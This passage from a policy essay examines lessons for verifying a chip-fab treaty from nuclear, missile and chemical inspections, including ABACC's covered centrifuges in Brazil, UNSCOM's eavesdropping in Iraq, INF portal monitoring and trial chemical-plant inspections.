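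The 1983 approach also had weaknesses. Some plants can now turn low-enriched uranium into bomb material faster than was assumed in 1983, which leaves inspectors less time to detect it. Since 1996, inspectors have wiped surfaces to check for traces of unexpectedly high enrichment. At some plants, the operator also reports every cylinder to an electronic "mailbox," where the entry can't be changed, and must hold the cylinder for a set time in case an inspector comes to check it. These measures make cheating harder without showing inspectors more of the centrifuges.

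Inspectors can also train away from working machines. The American Nuclear Society's *Decommissioned enrichment plant gets second life as safeguards training center* describes a planned training center for IAEA inspectors in a retired plant at Urenco's Capenhurst site in England. Fab inspectors could train in a retired fab, though its equipment would be several generations old.

### Aramar, on a navy base

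Surprise visits faced a harder test at Brazil's pilot enrichment plant at Aramar, about 100 kilometers from São Paulo, because the navy ran the plant and the visitors were Argentine. Argentine scientists and enrichment experts had first toured it in the late 1980s, before ABACC existed. Regular unannounced inspections began in early 1995.

Marzo explained how ABACC kept upcoming inspections secret from his own country, Brazil. His Argentine counterpart would tell him that a visit was likely within the next four weeks, and Marzo, as a Brazilian, would hear nothing more until it was over. The inspectors flew from Buenos Aires to Rio de Janeiro, spent half a day preparing, flew on to São Paulo and drove for about an hour. At the gate they showed their passports, and the operator checked their names against a list of people authorized to make such visits. The operator could then delay them for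 at most two hours, which was all the warning the plant had. If no inspector from Brazil's nuclear authority arrived in that time, they went in without one. The whole process took ABACC about three days.

Surprise inspections depended on the inspectors' freedom to travel. Argentines needed no visa for Brazil, so the Brazilian government didn't have to approve their trips in advance. A Chinese inspector bound for Arizona would need a visa, and the host would probably notice his arrival at the airport. For visits to be a surprise, an agreement on fabs would have to provide long-term visas and keep some inspectors in the host country permanently. But inspectors who lived there would have more opportunity to recruit spies.

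The base also made unannounced visits difficult in practice. Marzo mentioned its military hierarchy, military secrets and the other installations on the site. Brazil nevertheless accepted the visits, partly because it had covered its machines. Odair Gonçalves, the head of Brazil's nuclear energy commission, told Braun (2005), in *Brazil's Enrichment To Go On*, that panels had stood in front of the centrifuges at Aramar and that inspectors had not objected.

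### Resende and the panels

The panels caused an international dispute when Brazil built a much larger plant at Resende, about 100 kilometers from Rio de Janeiro. The state nuclear fuel company had ordered it from the navy in 2000. Early in 2004, Brazil turned IAEA inspectors away or let them in with much of the equipment hidden. It offered to let them test the uranium entering and leaving the plant, and the surrounding area.

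Brazil said it wanted to protect its centrifuges from industrial espionage. It said they were up to 30 percent more efficient than earlier ones, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil Denies IAEA Full Access to Enrichment Sites*. Gonçalves told Braun that magnets held up the rotor at both ends, rather than at only one end as in other designs, and that he believed nobody else had achieved this. Brazilian officials said development had cost nearly a billion dollars. They wanted permanent panels, reportedly because they feared that two hours would not be long enough to shield the machines before each visit.

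The IAEA wanted to see the centrifuges to make sure nobody was diverting material or technology. According to Gonçalves, it had accepted the panels at Aramar but changed its mind after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It also had to consider that if Brazil could hide its machines, Iran could ask to do the same.

On October 19, 2004, three IAEA inspectors visited Brazil's enrichment plant with officials from ABACC. Dawn's *UN experts inspect Brazilian N-plant* (2004) reported that the inspectors came from the United States, France and South Africa. American and French plants sold enrichment worldwide at the time, so two of the inspectors were citizens of countries that Brazil hoped to compete with. Brazil let them see pipes, valves and connections. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil Permits Greater IAEA Inspection* reports that panels hid the other components.

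In November, the two agencies tested checking the layout with photographs. ABACC's *Annual Report 2004* says this let them verify the design of the first cascade without seeing the centrifuges. The IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, announced an agreement in principle on November 25. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* quotes him as saying it would permit "credible inspections" and also protect Brazil's commercial secrets. According to *Brazil as Litmus Test*, a 2005 article by Squassoni and Fite, the compromise apparently let Brazil cover the bearings in the first group of four cascades but required it to redesign the casings for later ones. If the casing itself hides the bearing, the panel is unnecessary and an inspector can walk right up to the machine.

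ABACC had been easier to satisfy than the IAEA. Its Secretariat had agreed on an approach with Brazil in September 2003, and in April 2004 its Commission added measures recommended by a group of enrichment experts. Argentina, the neighbor with the most to fear from a Brazilian bomb, accepted covered machines before the IAEA did. It may have trusted Brazil more by then, or its officials may have wanted to keep the right to cover machines at Argentine plants.

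Some outsiders doubted that Brazil was worried about competitors at all. *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* (2004), by Gary Milhollin and Liz Palmer, argued that Brazil was more likely hiding where its centrifuges came from. It pointed to Karl-Heinz Schaab, a former employee of a German company that developed centrifuges for Urenco. Germany wanted him for selling centrifuge blueprints to Iraq, and Brazil had arrested him in 1996. The paper cited evidence that he and other experts had helped Brazil as well. Brazil maintained that the technology was entirely its own. A panel can hide a stolen design as well as an original one. In a Chinese fab, an inspector could not tell whether a cover was protecting a process recipe or concealing a machine bought in breach of export controls.

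### What a flow check can and cannot catch

Brazil's case for the panels rested on the claim that inspectors could check the uranium without seeing the machines. The arithmetic supports this up to a point. Suppose a plant takes in 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium containing 0.711 percent uranium-235, and makes a 4 percent product and tails of 0.25 percent. A centrifuge neither creates nor destroys uranium, so both the total weight and the weight of uranium-235 must be the same before and after. The amount of product therefore has to be

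1,000 × (0.711 − 0.25) / (4 − 0.25) = about 123 kilograms.

| | Uranium | Share of uranium-235 | Weight of uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | 1,000 kg | 0.711% | 7.11 kg |
| Product | 122.9 kg | 4% | 4.92 kg |
| Tails | 877.1 kg | 0.25% | 2.19 kg |

An inspector can fill in this table using only scales and samples, without knowing the centrifuges' rotor speed or bearing design. If the operator secretly removed 20 kilograms of product, the table would show 20 kilograms of uranium missing, including 0.8 kilograms of uranium-235.

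Real plants always have small gaps, because some uranium sticks to pipes and no measurement is perfect. The IAEA may ask for extra checks when the gap approaches 75 kilograms of uranium-235, which is the amount in 1,875 kilograms of the 4 percent product. Larger plants need more accurate measurements, because 75 kilograms is a smaller share of the uranium-235 they handle. In a plant that processed 1,000 tonnes of feed a year, it would be about 1 percent of the 7,110 kilograms handled.

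A cheat who feeds in undeclared uranium can avoid the problem, because the declared feed, product and tails will still balance. Milhollin and Palmer argued that a screen would make it hard to rule out a connection between the centrifuges and a hidden supply of uranium. Brazil could then build up a secret stockpile while inspectors believed the plant was less efficient than it was.

Engineers measure a plant's capacity in separative work units, which express how much isotope sorting its centrifuges do. Processing the 1,000 kilograms in the example takes about 717 units. Milhollin and Palmer assumed that Resende would have a capacity of 100,000 units a year by 2010. If Brazil declared only 80,000, the hidden 20,000 could turn about 28 tonnes of undeclared feed into 3.4 tonnes of product containing 137 kilograms of uranium-235, well above the 75 kilograms that concern the IAEA.

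At some plants, the IAEA compares declared production with the plant's design capacity. But to judge whether the stated capacity is true, inspectors need to know roughly what each machine can do, and Brazil said it had to keep that information from competitors. Efficiency per machine is both evidence for inspectors and a trade secret, as yield is in a fab.

The reply to Milhollin and Palmer is that hidden uranium still has to get in and out. The plan for Resende added seals and surveillance at the points where gas enters and leaves the cascades, and Squassoni and Fite reported that IAEA officials were confident in the plan. Inspectors could also check the visible pipes for an extra connection. Wipe samples would help detect bomb-grade production but would be little help in detecting extra reactor-grade material, because it leaves the same traces as the declared product.

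This reply is fairly convincing if inspectors know every point where gas can enter or leave. Milhollin and Palmer published their article a month before the November agreement, and their objection applies more strongly to the screen Brazil first proposed than to the final arrangement. To catch a secret supply, inspectors needed to see the pipes far more than the bearings. The compromise was possible because the pipes and bearings were separate, so inspectors could see the pipes without seeing the bearings.

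### The centrifuge factory

At his 1996 talk, someone asked Marzo whether the IAEA could inspect a factory that made centrifuges. He predicted that Argentina and Brazil would refuse. He said they might consider a request to visit an unfinished enrichment plant because that plant, unlike a centrifuge factory, would one day contain uranium.

His reason concerned the scope of nuclear inspections, but the risk to secrets would also be much greater in the factory. An enrichment plant's rotors spin inside closed casings, while in the factory rotors and bearings may lie on a bench before assembly, and workers may be testing them or correcting their faults. Covering all this with a panel would leave the inspector little useful to check.

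Other countries have been more willing. Under the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives the IAEA wider access, states declare where they make rotor tubes and assemble centrifuges. The agency can ask to visit these places, and the host can use managed access. Argentina and Brazil had not signed such a protocol when Squassoni and Fite wrote in 2005.

A fab is more like a factory that makes centrifuges than an enrichment plant that uses them. Inspectors would come to check the manufacture of the controlled product, and the fab's most valuable secrets are in how it makes that product. ABACC's inspections at Aramar and Resende left out the manufacturing process, so its experience there does not cover the hardest part of the problem, which is protecting that process.

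### A record without known leaks

There is no publicly known case of an ABACC or Euratom inspector passing a plant's secrets to his government or to a company. Milhollin and Palmer, who criticized the panels, thought the IAEA also had a long history of protecting commercial secrets. This is some evidence that inspectors can work in sensitive plants for decades without a public scandal, but much weaker evidence that none of them has ever spied.

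The inspectorates look for missing uranium, and their accounts would not show the theft of a design. ABACC could truthfully report in 2004 that it had found no sign of diverted material whether or not someone had memorized the layout of a cascade. A plant that did discover a leak might prefer to remove the inspector quietly, since other buyers could learn from the publicity that its technology was available. If each successful theft had a one-in-five chance of becoming public, the chance that three thefts would all remain secret would be about half.

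Argentina also had less immediate use for Brazil's centrifuge designs because its own plant in the mid-1990s used gaseous diffusion, an older method that pushes the gas through porous barriers. An Argentine engineer could not simply have copied a Brazilian bearing into his machines, though he might still have wanted it for a future centrifuge program. Inspectors had few opportunities to steal designs, since ABACC made only four unannounced inspections in Brazil in 2004. The lack of leaks may owe more to the panels covering Brazil's centrifuges than to the inspectors' honesty.

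Much the same is true of Urenco's plants in Europe. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands shared the technology, so a German inspector at a Dutch plant had little reason to steal it for Germany. France is a better test, because it sold enrichment from a diffusion plant in competition with Urenco and its nationals could serve as Euratom inspectors. In 2006 a French company bought a half share in Urenco's centrifuge manufacturing business, which suggests that France had not obtained an equally good design by other means. But France was an ally and could buy the technology, whereas Washington is very unlikely to offer Beijing a share in a leading-edge fab.

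Urenco lost centrifuge designs to a contractor's employee. In 1972, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch engineering firm that did research for Urenco's Dutch partner. The firm had him translate German centrifuge documents, and he spent time at the enrichment plant in Almelo. By the time he left for Pakistan at the end of 1975, he had copied designs and collected the names of parts suppliers. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict on procedural grounds. Khan built Pakistan's enrichment program, and in 2004 he admitted supplying the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

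Khan had documents, years of access and colleagues who answered his questions, all of which an inspector at a covered plant lacks. Schaab, like Khan, had worked for one of Urenco's contractors. Their cases show how much an employee recruited through an inspection could give away, though two cases are too few to establish that employees are more likely to steal than inspectors, particularly since a plant has far more employees.

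The theft became widely known only in 1979, after Pakistan's purchases of centrifuge parts in Europe attracted attention. A country that steals a centrifuge design has to build a plant, buy unusual components and explain what they are for. A chipmaker that copied a rival's etching step would already own the equipment, and the only visible result might be a higher yield, which its engineers had been trying to achieve anyway.

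## When inspectors spied, and how hostile states inspected each other

ABACC and Euratom have had no public spying scandal, but one helped to end the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM). The UN Security Council set up UNSCOM after the Gulf War to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and its inspectors searched Iraq from 1991 to 1998. UNSCOM borrowed most of its inspectors from governments and relied on those governments, above all the United States, for intelligence about where to look.

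### Eavesdropping in Baghdad

Iraq concealed weapons and documents, and its officials often seemed to know where the inspectors were going next. In February 1996, according to a press report archived by the Global Policy Forum, UNSCOM began to eavesdrop on them. Inspectors at its Baghdad headquarters used scanners and other equipment from the United States to follow the Iraqi units that were hiding material. The eavesdropping served the search the Security Council had ordered, but some of the same units guarded Saddam Hussein, so the intercepts also contained information about his security.

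According to the Arms Control Association, the Clinton administration confirmed part of this in January 1999, saying that at UNSCOM's request it had provided aerial photographs and installed equipment in Iraq to intercept the security services' coded radio messages. Washington gave the intercepts about weapons to UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, and his American deputy, and kept other material for itself. In *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999), officials called this extra intelligence a byproduct of the inspectors' mission and denied that they had worked with UNSCOM to overthrow Saddam. They conceded to Time that the intercepts could help to track Saddam's guards and identify bombing targets, though one official said they "helped us only moderately."

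A more serious allegation followed in March, when the Washington Post, citing unnamed US officials, reported that American technicians had hidden antennas in UNSCOM equipment to pick up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. The technicians had installed the equipment in 1996 to send pictures to Baghdad from UNSCOM's cameras at Iraqi sites. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* summarizes the report. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, the Post said UNSCOM had neither known of the operation nor benefited from it. A White House spokesman acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but would not discuss whether it had done so without UNSCOM's knowledge.

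If the Post was right, a government turned an inspectorate's monitoring equipment into a listening device without telling the inspectorate. To prevent that, the host would have had to take the equipment apart or supply it themselves. Rules about what inspectors may see or repeat would not have been enough. A chipmaker would have the same worry about sealed cameras from a rival government.

Other claims are harder to assess. The New York Times, as quoted in Solomon's *War and Forgetfulness*, wrote that US officials admitted American spies had worked undercover on inspection teams. Vest and Madsen (1999) noted that press accounts disagreed about which agencies took part and how. In one version a single CIA officer set up an automatic device, and in another several military intelligence officers planted bugs. Vest and Madsen also alleged that other countries, notably France and Russia, had used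 inspectors as spies. Press reports said that the United States used information from UNSCOM to choose targets when it bombed Iraq in December 1998. Officials conceded only that the intercepts could have been used this way.

### What the spying cost

The inspectors left Iraq just before the bombing, taking the listening devices out in their baggage, and Iraq did not let them back. Iraq had already stopped most cooperation that autumn, so the newspaper stories cannot have caused the break, but they made it harder to repair. Crossette (1999) reported in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* that officials and diplomats at the UN doubted the inspection system would survive, and that some feared for other UN disarmament work. UN inspectors did not return until November 2002. For almost four years the United States had no inspectors on the ground in a country it suspected of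 rearming, which was a lot to lose for moderately useful intercepts.

The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with a new body, UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees rather than staff on loan. Its head, Hans Blix, would accept intelligence from governments but not supply any in return. But a critic of UNSCOM quoted by the Institute for Public Accuracy noted that UNMOVIC had 30 American inspectors, more than from any other country, and warned that Iraq might again see the inspectors as an American tool.

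Scott Ritter, a former US Marine who worked for UNSCOM, describes why its loaned staff were a weakness. In *Arms Control, With a Heart* (Truthdig, 2017), he writes that the CIA began pressing UNSCOM in 1991, and that two American officers who ran its operations, Douglas Englund and Tom Brock, resisted. Both were still serving officers, and Washington recalled Brock that December and, by Ritter's account, forced him to retire. Englund later persuaded the UN to hire Ritter as a permanent employee, partly to put him out of the CIA's reach. Ritter is a partisan witness who has long quarreled with the CIA and greatly admires Englund. Still, any inspectorate with borrowed staff, including ABACC, would have the weakness he describes.

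Cutting inspectors off from intelligence agencies altogether would weaken verification. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, argues that sharing intelligence is risky for both sides but critical to verification, because agencies often find the suspicious sites that inspectors can then visit. An agency can tip off inspectors about a suspicious building and receive only a finding on compliance in return. UNSCOM's intercept operation went wrong because the government that supplied the equipment also received the raw intercepts.

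### Inspecting the other superpower

Englund and Brock had come to UNSCOM from inspections in the Soviet Union. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, the two countries agreed to destroy 2,692 ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers and to inspect each other without an international agency. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examines 33 arms control treaties and finds that bilateral ones use the parties' own inspectors 95 percent of the time. The paper favors a new international inspectorate for a multilateral AI treaty, but a deal between Washington and Beijing alone would probably start from the INF model.

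The treaty gave Americans access to 130 Soviet sites and the Soviets access to 31 American ones, some of them in Western Europe. Teams of ten first had 24 hours at each site to check the declared number of missiles and launchers. For the next three years, each side could make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year. National escorts had to meet every team and stay with it throughout, according to the official history of the US inspections, part of which the Federation of American Scientists hosts online.

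Each government proposed up to 200 traveling inspectors, up to 200 people to monitor factories and up to 200 aircrew, and the other government could strike names from the lists. Officers from both sides then spent the spring of 1988 settling more than a hundred practical points, including what an inspector could carry in his pockets. *On-Site Inspections INF Treaty*, the On-Site Inspection Agency's official history, mentions a notebook, paper, something to write with, a flashlight and a compass. The negotiators also standardized the cameras and measuring equipment, so a host knew in advance what each device should look like.

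Striking names from inspector lists did not keep out people with intelligence experience. The first head of the American agency, General Roland Lajoie, had commanded the US military liaison mission in East Germany. Ritter writes that the mission's unstated job was to spy on Soviet forces there. Several of its veterans became inspectors because they spoke Russian and knew Soviet weapons. A host can reject only the intelligence officers it recognizes. The INF arrangements made more sense if the host assumed every visitor was a spy, whereas ABACC and Euratom expect inspectors to keep secrets.

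### What counterintelligence officers feared

In the summer of 1988, ten Soviet inspectors landed in San Diego to visit a General Dynamics plant that had made launch systems for cruise missiles. General Dynamics was also high on a list of Soviet technology targets that a KGB officer had given to French intelligence. An Air Force spokesman said, "In effect, they've got the run of the place." In the Los Angeles Times' *Increase in Espionage Feared*, an American official said that FBI agents would be "hanging from the rafters" and that the visitors would be ten of the KGB's best.

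The officials had reason to worry about visitors. Washington had expelled 13 Soviet diplomats from San Francisco two years earlier and cut the consulate's staff from 41 to 26. The FBI thought Moscow would make up for the lost spies by using delegations, students and its allies' intelligence services. Inspectors were a small share of the visitors, but they had a legal right to enter defense plants.

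The agency created a deputy director for counterintelligence, chosen by the head of the FBI. Before the Senate approved the treaty, its Select Committee on Intelligence heard experts on the danger from Soviet inspectors in the United States and the danger to American inspectors in the Soviet Union. According to the committee's *Report of the Select Committee on Intelligence* (1989), their testimony went into a classified 350-page study. The public version gives no findings on either danger.

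Ritter worked on the second danger as a junior counterintelligence officer. His superiors thought a ten-person team on a short visit gave the Soviets little chance to recruit anyone. They worried more about Americans who would live for months beside a Soviet missile factory. Ritter says he won approval to give these people random lie-detector tests and to post three counterintelligence officers among them. Englund, who was to lead the group, called the plan lunacy and counterproductive. Lajoie let Englund choose the three officers, took one of the lie-detector tests and then quietly ended the testing.

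### Outside the gates

Englund's group would watch the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, about 1,000 kilometers east of Moscow. It had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two looked alike, so the Soviets could have shipped SS-20s as SS-25s. To prevent this, the negotiators agreed to station up to 30 Americans at the gate around the clock. In return, the Soviets could watch a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah, owned by a private company, Hercules. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*, no other American defense plant has had continuous Soviet inspection.

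Neither team could enter the factory it was watching.

| | Magna | Votkinsk |
|---|---|---|
| Work at the plant | Rocket motors; those for the banned Pershing II until 1987 | Final assembly of the permitted SS-25 |
| Monitors | Up to 30 Soviets | Up to 30 Americans, as many as 23 of them contractors |
| What they could inspect | Departing cargo big enough to be a Pershing II first stage | Departing cargo big enough to be a banned missile |
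| Main instruments | Measuring tape and a fixed rod | Tape, infrared sensors and, from 1990, an X-ray scanner |
| Time off | Escorted outings, but no visits to private homes | A compound of about 2.5 acres; escorted outings, with a day's notice |

At Magna, Hercules and the US government put up a double fence two miles long and nine feet high around the 185-acre site, built a special exit road for large loads, and trained every employee in the treaty and security. The Federation of American Scientists pages describe these preparations, which took about five months. The Soviet monitors would always have American escorts "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more," Lajoie told the local press.

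Between 400 and 500 vehicles went in and out each week. The Soviets could watch all those that left but could inspect only loads at least 3.68 meters long and 1.02 meters across, the size of a Pershing II first stage. According to the Federation of American Scientists pages, the Americans declared which loads were large enough and the Soviets measured them. The measurements did not reveal a rocket motor's secrets, which lie in its propellant and in how workers cast it.

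Votkinsk was harder, because the Americans had to tell one missile from another inside a closed container. They brought a large X-ray scanner called CargoScan. An image of an SS-25's interior could reveal more than the treaty entitled the Americans to know. In February 1990 Soviet officials raised objections about how the Americans would store the magnetic tapes, who would run the scanner and whether its X-rays were safe. On March 1 they refused to let a railcar go through the scanner. The car sat in a building under American observation for eight days. Then the Soviets took it out, and two more missiles left the same day without a scan.

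Washington lodged a formal protest. Delegations from both capitals spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes to the procedures that met the Soviet concerns without making the scanner less effective, according to the account on the Federation of American Scientists site. Scans began before the end of March. The history does not show how far the Soviets were protecting a design and how far they were stalling. Either way, they had inspected the inspectors' equipment and delayed its use until they were satisfied, which Iraq could not do with UNSCOM's cameras.

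The monitors stayed at the two plants until May 31, 2001, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Americans remained at Votkinsk until 2009 under another treaty, START, which the two countries signed in 1991 to limit long-range missiles. Meanwhile, the Pentagon turned what it had improvised at Magna into a permanent program. *Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program* (1996) describes this program, which dates from 1990, helps defense plants prepare for foreign inspectors, and includes the CIA and the FBI among its members. Commercial fabs have no equivalent, though much of the advice on hiding a production line from a visitor would presumably apply to them.

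Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the INF and START systems had no known major failures, meaning failures to detect cheating. That finding does not cover theft of secrets by the monitors, but no case from Magna or Votkinsk is publicly known. The simplest explanation is that monitors at a gate had little to steal. Escorts and limits on outings must have made it harder to recruit plant workers, but the record does not show how much. Gate checks also depended on the product's size, since a missile stage is several meters long and cannot be carried out in a briefcase the way a tray of chips can.

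### A crate from Semipalatinsk

In the same summer of 1988, the Soviets caught an American team taking material it had no right to remove from their main nuclear test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The team was there to prepare for an experiment in which each country would measure one of the other's underground explosions. On July 17, Soviet officials found soil, rock, tools and wire in a crate of personal belongings bound for the United States. The samples could have helped American scientists estimate the power of Soviet bombs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Protest U.S. Removal of A-Test Items*.

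The crate belonged to a US official and two contractors. A senior American official denied any deliberate spying, and another said it was presumably an innocent mistake but admitted that the team had broken the agreement. Moscow complained privately and demanded that the three leave. Two had already gone, and Moscow let the third stay after Washington denied he was responsible. The experiment went ahead in September. The outcome was milder than Iraq's break with UNSCOM, partly because both governments wanted the experiment and partly because a luggage check had stopped the loss.

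### Refusing inspectors by nationality

Iraq had tried to expel American inspectors well before the newspapers exposed the eavesdropping. In November 1997 it ordered them out, calling them spies. Butler withdrew nearly all the other inspectors too rather than continue without the Americans, and Iraq let the full team return about a week later. The spying complaint gave Iraq a pretext for obstructing a search for weapons it had been ordered to give up, but it was also partly true, because UNSCOM's listening operation was by then more than a year old.

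Iran's refusals have been more effective, because its safeguards agreement with the IAEA allows them. In January 2007, after the Security Council imposed sanctions, Iran barred 38 inspectors. In 2010 it barred two more by name, accusing them of a false report. The IAEA (2023) announced that Iran withdrew its acceptance of several of the agency's leading enrichment specialists on September 16, 2023. Diplomats told Voice of America that Iran had rejected eight, all French or German. Dawn's *IAEA condemns Iran's barring of inspectors* (2023) reports that the team already had no American or British members.

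When Iran excluded the eight inspectors, its foreign ministry said it was retaliating for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain (Al-Monitor, *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion*, 2023). Iran did not accuse the inspectors of spying. The IAEA accepted that the agreement formally permitted the exclusion but said it directly and severely affected the agency's work.

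A host can do this by rejecting only a few inspectors. More than 100 were assigned to Iran, and the agency lost eight, less than a tenth of its list. But those eight made up about a third of its most experienced people, and one diplomat said that only one enrichment expert remained. Nominating three people for every post to absorb refusals would therefore not be enough for fabs. The inspectorate would need spares in each specialty. Few people may understand lithography well enough to spot an undeclared production line, and a host could reject most of them while staying within a generous overall quota.

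Under the INF Treaty, a government that struck good inspectors off the list for political reasons could expect to lose its own. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often brought up how the Americans were treating Soviet inspectors in Magna, Utah, and the two American commanders flew there to see for themselves. Iran has no inspectors abroad to lose this way. The United States and China would both have some, which should restrain them. The restraint would be weaker if one side cared much less about its inspections than the other, for instance because it had good intelligence from other sources.

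### The cases nobody reported

All of this evidence comes from spying that was exposed. The spying through UNSCOM became public because American officials talked to American reporters, and a Soviet official discovered the spying at Semipalatinsk by looking in a crate. The allegation that France and Russia also used UNSCOM remains unconfirmed. It may be false, or their officials may have been more discreet. A list of known cases therefore makes the United States look like the main offender. It also overstates the share of spying that involves hidden antennas and bags of rock, because physical objects can be found.

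Engineers who spy by remembering what they see leave no evidence. Soviet inspectors made short-notice visits to American plants and bases for years, and what they reported to Moscow about matters outside the treaty is not public, nor is what American inspectors reported to Washington. There is some reason to think that little was lost to the monitors at the gates, because both governments knew where the monitors stood and what they could measure. But a fab inspection might require something closer to the visits inside buildings, and for those the lack of a scandal is much weaker evidence that losses were small.

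## Trial inspections of private chemical plants

To find out what an inspector could steal inside a factory, an American team sent someone into a Monsanto plant in Luling, Louisiana, with orders to steal it. The plant made ingredients for the weedkiller Roundup. Diplomats in Geneva were then negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that bans chemical weapons and lets international inspectors into private plants. The plant hosted the third US "national trial inspection," a rehearsal in which a country tried out the draft rules on one of its own plants.

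The treaty covers private industry because ordinary chemical plants can make weapons. Thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint ink, turns into mustard agent in a single step. Inspectors have to determine what a plant makes and where the product goes. This can bring them closer to the manufacturing process than ABACC's inspectors came to the covered centrifuges at Aramar.

### An engineer with orders to spy

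The Luling team included a Monsanto chemical engineer who did not know how the plant worked. His job was to collect as much useful proprietary information as he could, and he spent two and a half days auditing records and looking at the equipment. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress, he deduced enough about the process to save a competitor significant development time and money.

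The office thought this might be a worst case, because the engineer had no inspection duties and his escorts watched him less closely than the rest of the team. But the amount of time he had was realistic, since the treaty allows two routine inspections a year, of up to 96 hours each, at plants handling the more sensitive dual-use chemicals. A real spy might also be better prepared. An industrial-security expert told the office that such a person would arrive knowing a great deal about the plant and with a list of specific questions. Monsanto's engineer had a much vaguer assignment, though he presumably knew his own company's habits.

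Some of what an inspector might notice is easy to hide. Container labels can identify suppliers and show how pure the raw materials are, and instrument panels display temperatures and pressures, but covering these with tape may be enough. The layout of the pipes is harder to hide because tracing them is part of the inspection, and a trained engineer can combine the layout with the plant's diagrams to work out some of the flows.

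### Spain hides almost nothing

Spain tried the opposite approach at one of its seven major chemical plants, where the company gave inspectors open access to the site. Spain's report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991), the forum that drafted the treaty, describes a team of seven: two chemical industry managers, two weapons specialists from the defense ministry, an auditor and two diplomats. The plant made ingredients for plastics, along with a by-product on one of the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals. The company had a week's notice and withheld only the computer database that stored its production processes.

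The inspectors had about one day at the plant, since they spent the first day of the three-day exercise on introductions and the third on their report. That was enough to satisfy them that the plant's activities matched its declaration. They also concluded that an expert could obtain important information just by looking carefully, unless the company restricted him.

The auditor applied an efficiency factor to each production unit to calculate how much it should have made, then compared the result with the company's books. The figures matched perfectly. An inspector might check a fab's output in much the same way, using yield in place of the efficiency factor. The Spanish team thought no honest company would seriously object to supplying the factor. American companies were more wary, and the Office of Technology Assessment listed production yields among the sensitive files that a plant should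 not have to open. Without the factor, the auditor could still have checked invoices against shipments, but he could not have calculated how much the plant should have produced.

The company's main protection was an agreement, signed by every member of the team, not to use what they learned for any purpose unrelated to the inspection. It covered all information because the team did not think it feasible to separate confidential data from the rest. Relying on such an agreement is reasonable among Spaniards who could face a Spanish court, but much less so with a rival country's inspectors.

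In the second US trial, the host company provided a locked container at the plant for drawings that inspectors would need again. The inspectors took away some calculations and sketches for their report, but no confidential drawings or operating procedures.

### What a sample gives away

Inspectors can also learn about a process from samples, without seeing the equipment. At Luling, scientists from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory collected soil and water to test whether samples could show what process a building housed, and from how far away. *Environmental sampling and analysis in support of NTI-3* lists the chemicals they looked for, which included an ingredient of the painkiller acetaminophen and one of Roundup. Samples that revealed a process would help an inspectorate catch a cheat, who would find it harder to clean the ground than a pipe, but they would also let an inspector take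 away part of a company's secret.

In Spain, the company's staff took the samples and analyzed them in the plant's own laboratory while the inspectors watched. This kept the samples on site but required the inspectors to trust the host's equipment. The inspectors warned that they would often need more samples, as well as analysis by people and laboratories independent of the plant.

The treaty lets a company ask for on-site analysis that tests only whether a controlled chemical is present. This resembles the go/no-go test at enrichment plants, and it works because the inspectors have a list of chemicals to look for. Fab inspectors would have no equivalent list, because permitted and forbidden chips contain the same materials and differ in their design.

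### Friendly inspectors

By mid-1991, governments had held more than 40 trial inspections. *Implementation of a Treaty Banning Chemical Weapons* (Ross, Sams and Wright, 1991), a study for the US arms control agency, reviewed them and noted that all had used only citizens of the country running the trial. The hosts were cooperative, and nobody on the teams was working for a foreign intelligence service.

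The friendly atmosphere of the Spanish trial could bias its results in either direction. A host that trusts its visitors hides less, so the trial may overstate what inspectors would see at a more guarded plant. But an inspector with no reason to spy doesn't try very hard, so it may also understate what a motivated inspector would learn. Inspectors at Luling had a motive, but not the support a government could give. An intelligence service could tell an inspector which problem its country's engineers were stuck on, then combine what he saw with stolen files. The published results of both trials also cover only what inspectors could observe, not whether they could have recruited an employee or planted a device.

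According to Ross and colleagues, Soviet delegations visited two commercial chemical plants in the United States in the year before June 1991, under an agreement between the two governments. The plants were Akzo's in West Virginia and DuPont's Chambers Works in New Jersey. Monsanto was willing to go further. In September 1991, a few weeks after the Luling report came out, its vice president Will Carpenter (1991) wrote to a Harvard biochemist that the company had committed to providing a site for a challenge inspection, one made on suspicion of cheating, with "the Russians." Monsanto knew how much one engineer had learned at Luling but evidently thought it could manage the risk. It may also have wanted good publicity, since napalm and Agent Orange had damaged the industry's reputation.

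The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that inspections might add only marginally to the threat, because bribing or hiring an employee would almost certainly be easier than placing a spy on an inspection team. It cited a 1992 survey in which eight of 11 chemical companies reported attempts to steal their secrets. Only 246 of the 5,000 companies surveyed, from many industries, replied, so victims may be overrepresented. The argument is also weaker for leading-edge fabs, because US export law already limits what Chinese visitors may see, and an inspection adds more when it is harder for a rival to get in by other means.

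### The Confidentiality Annex

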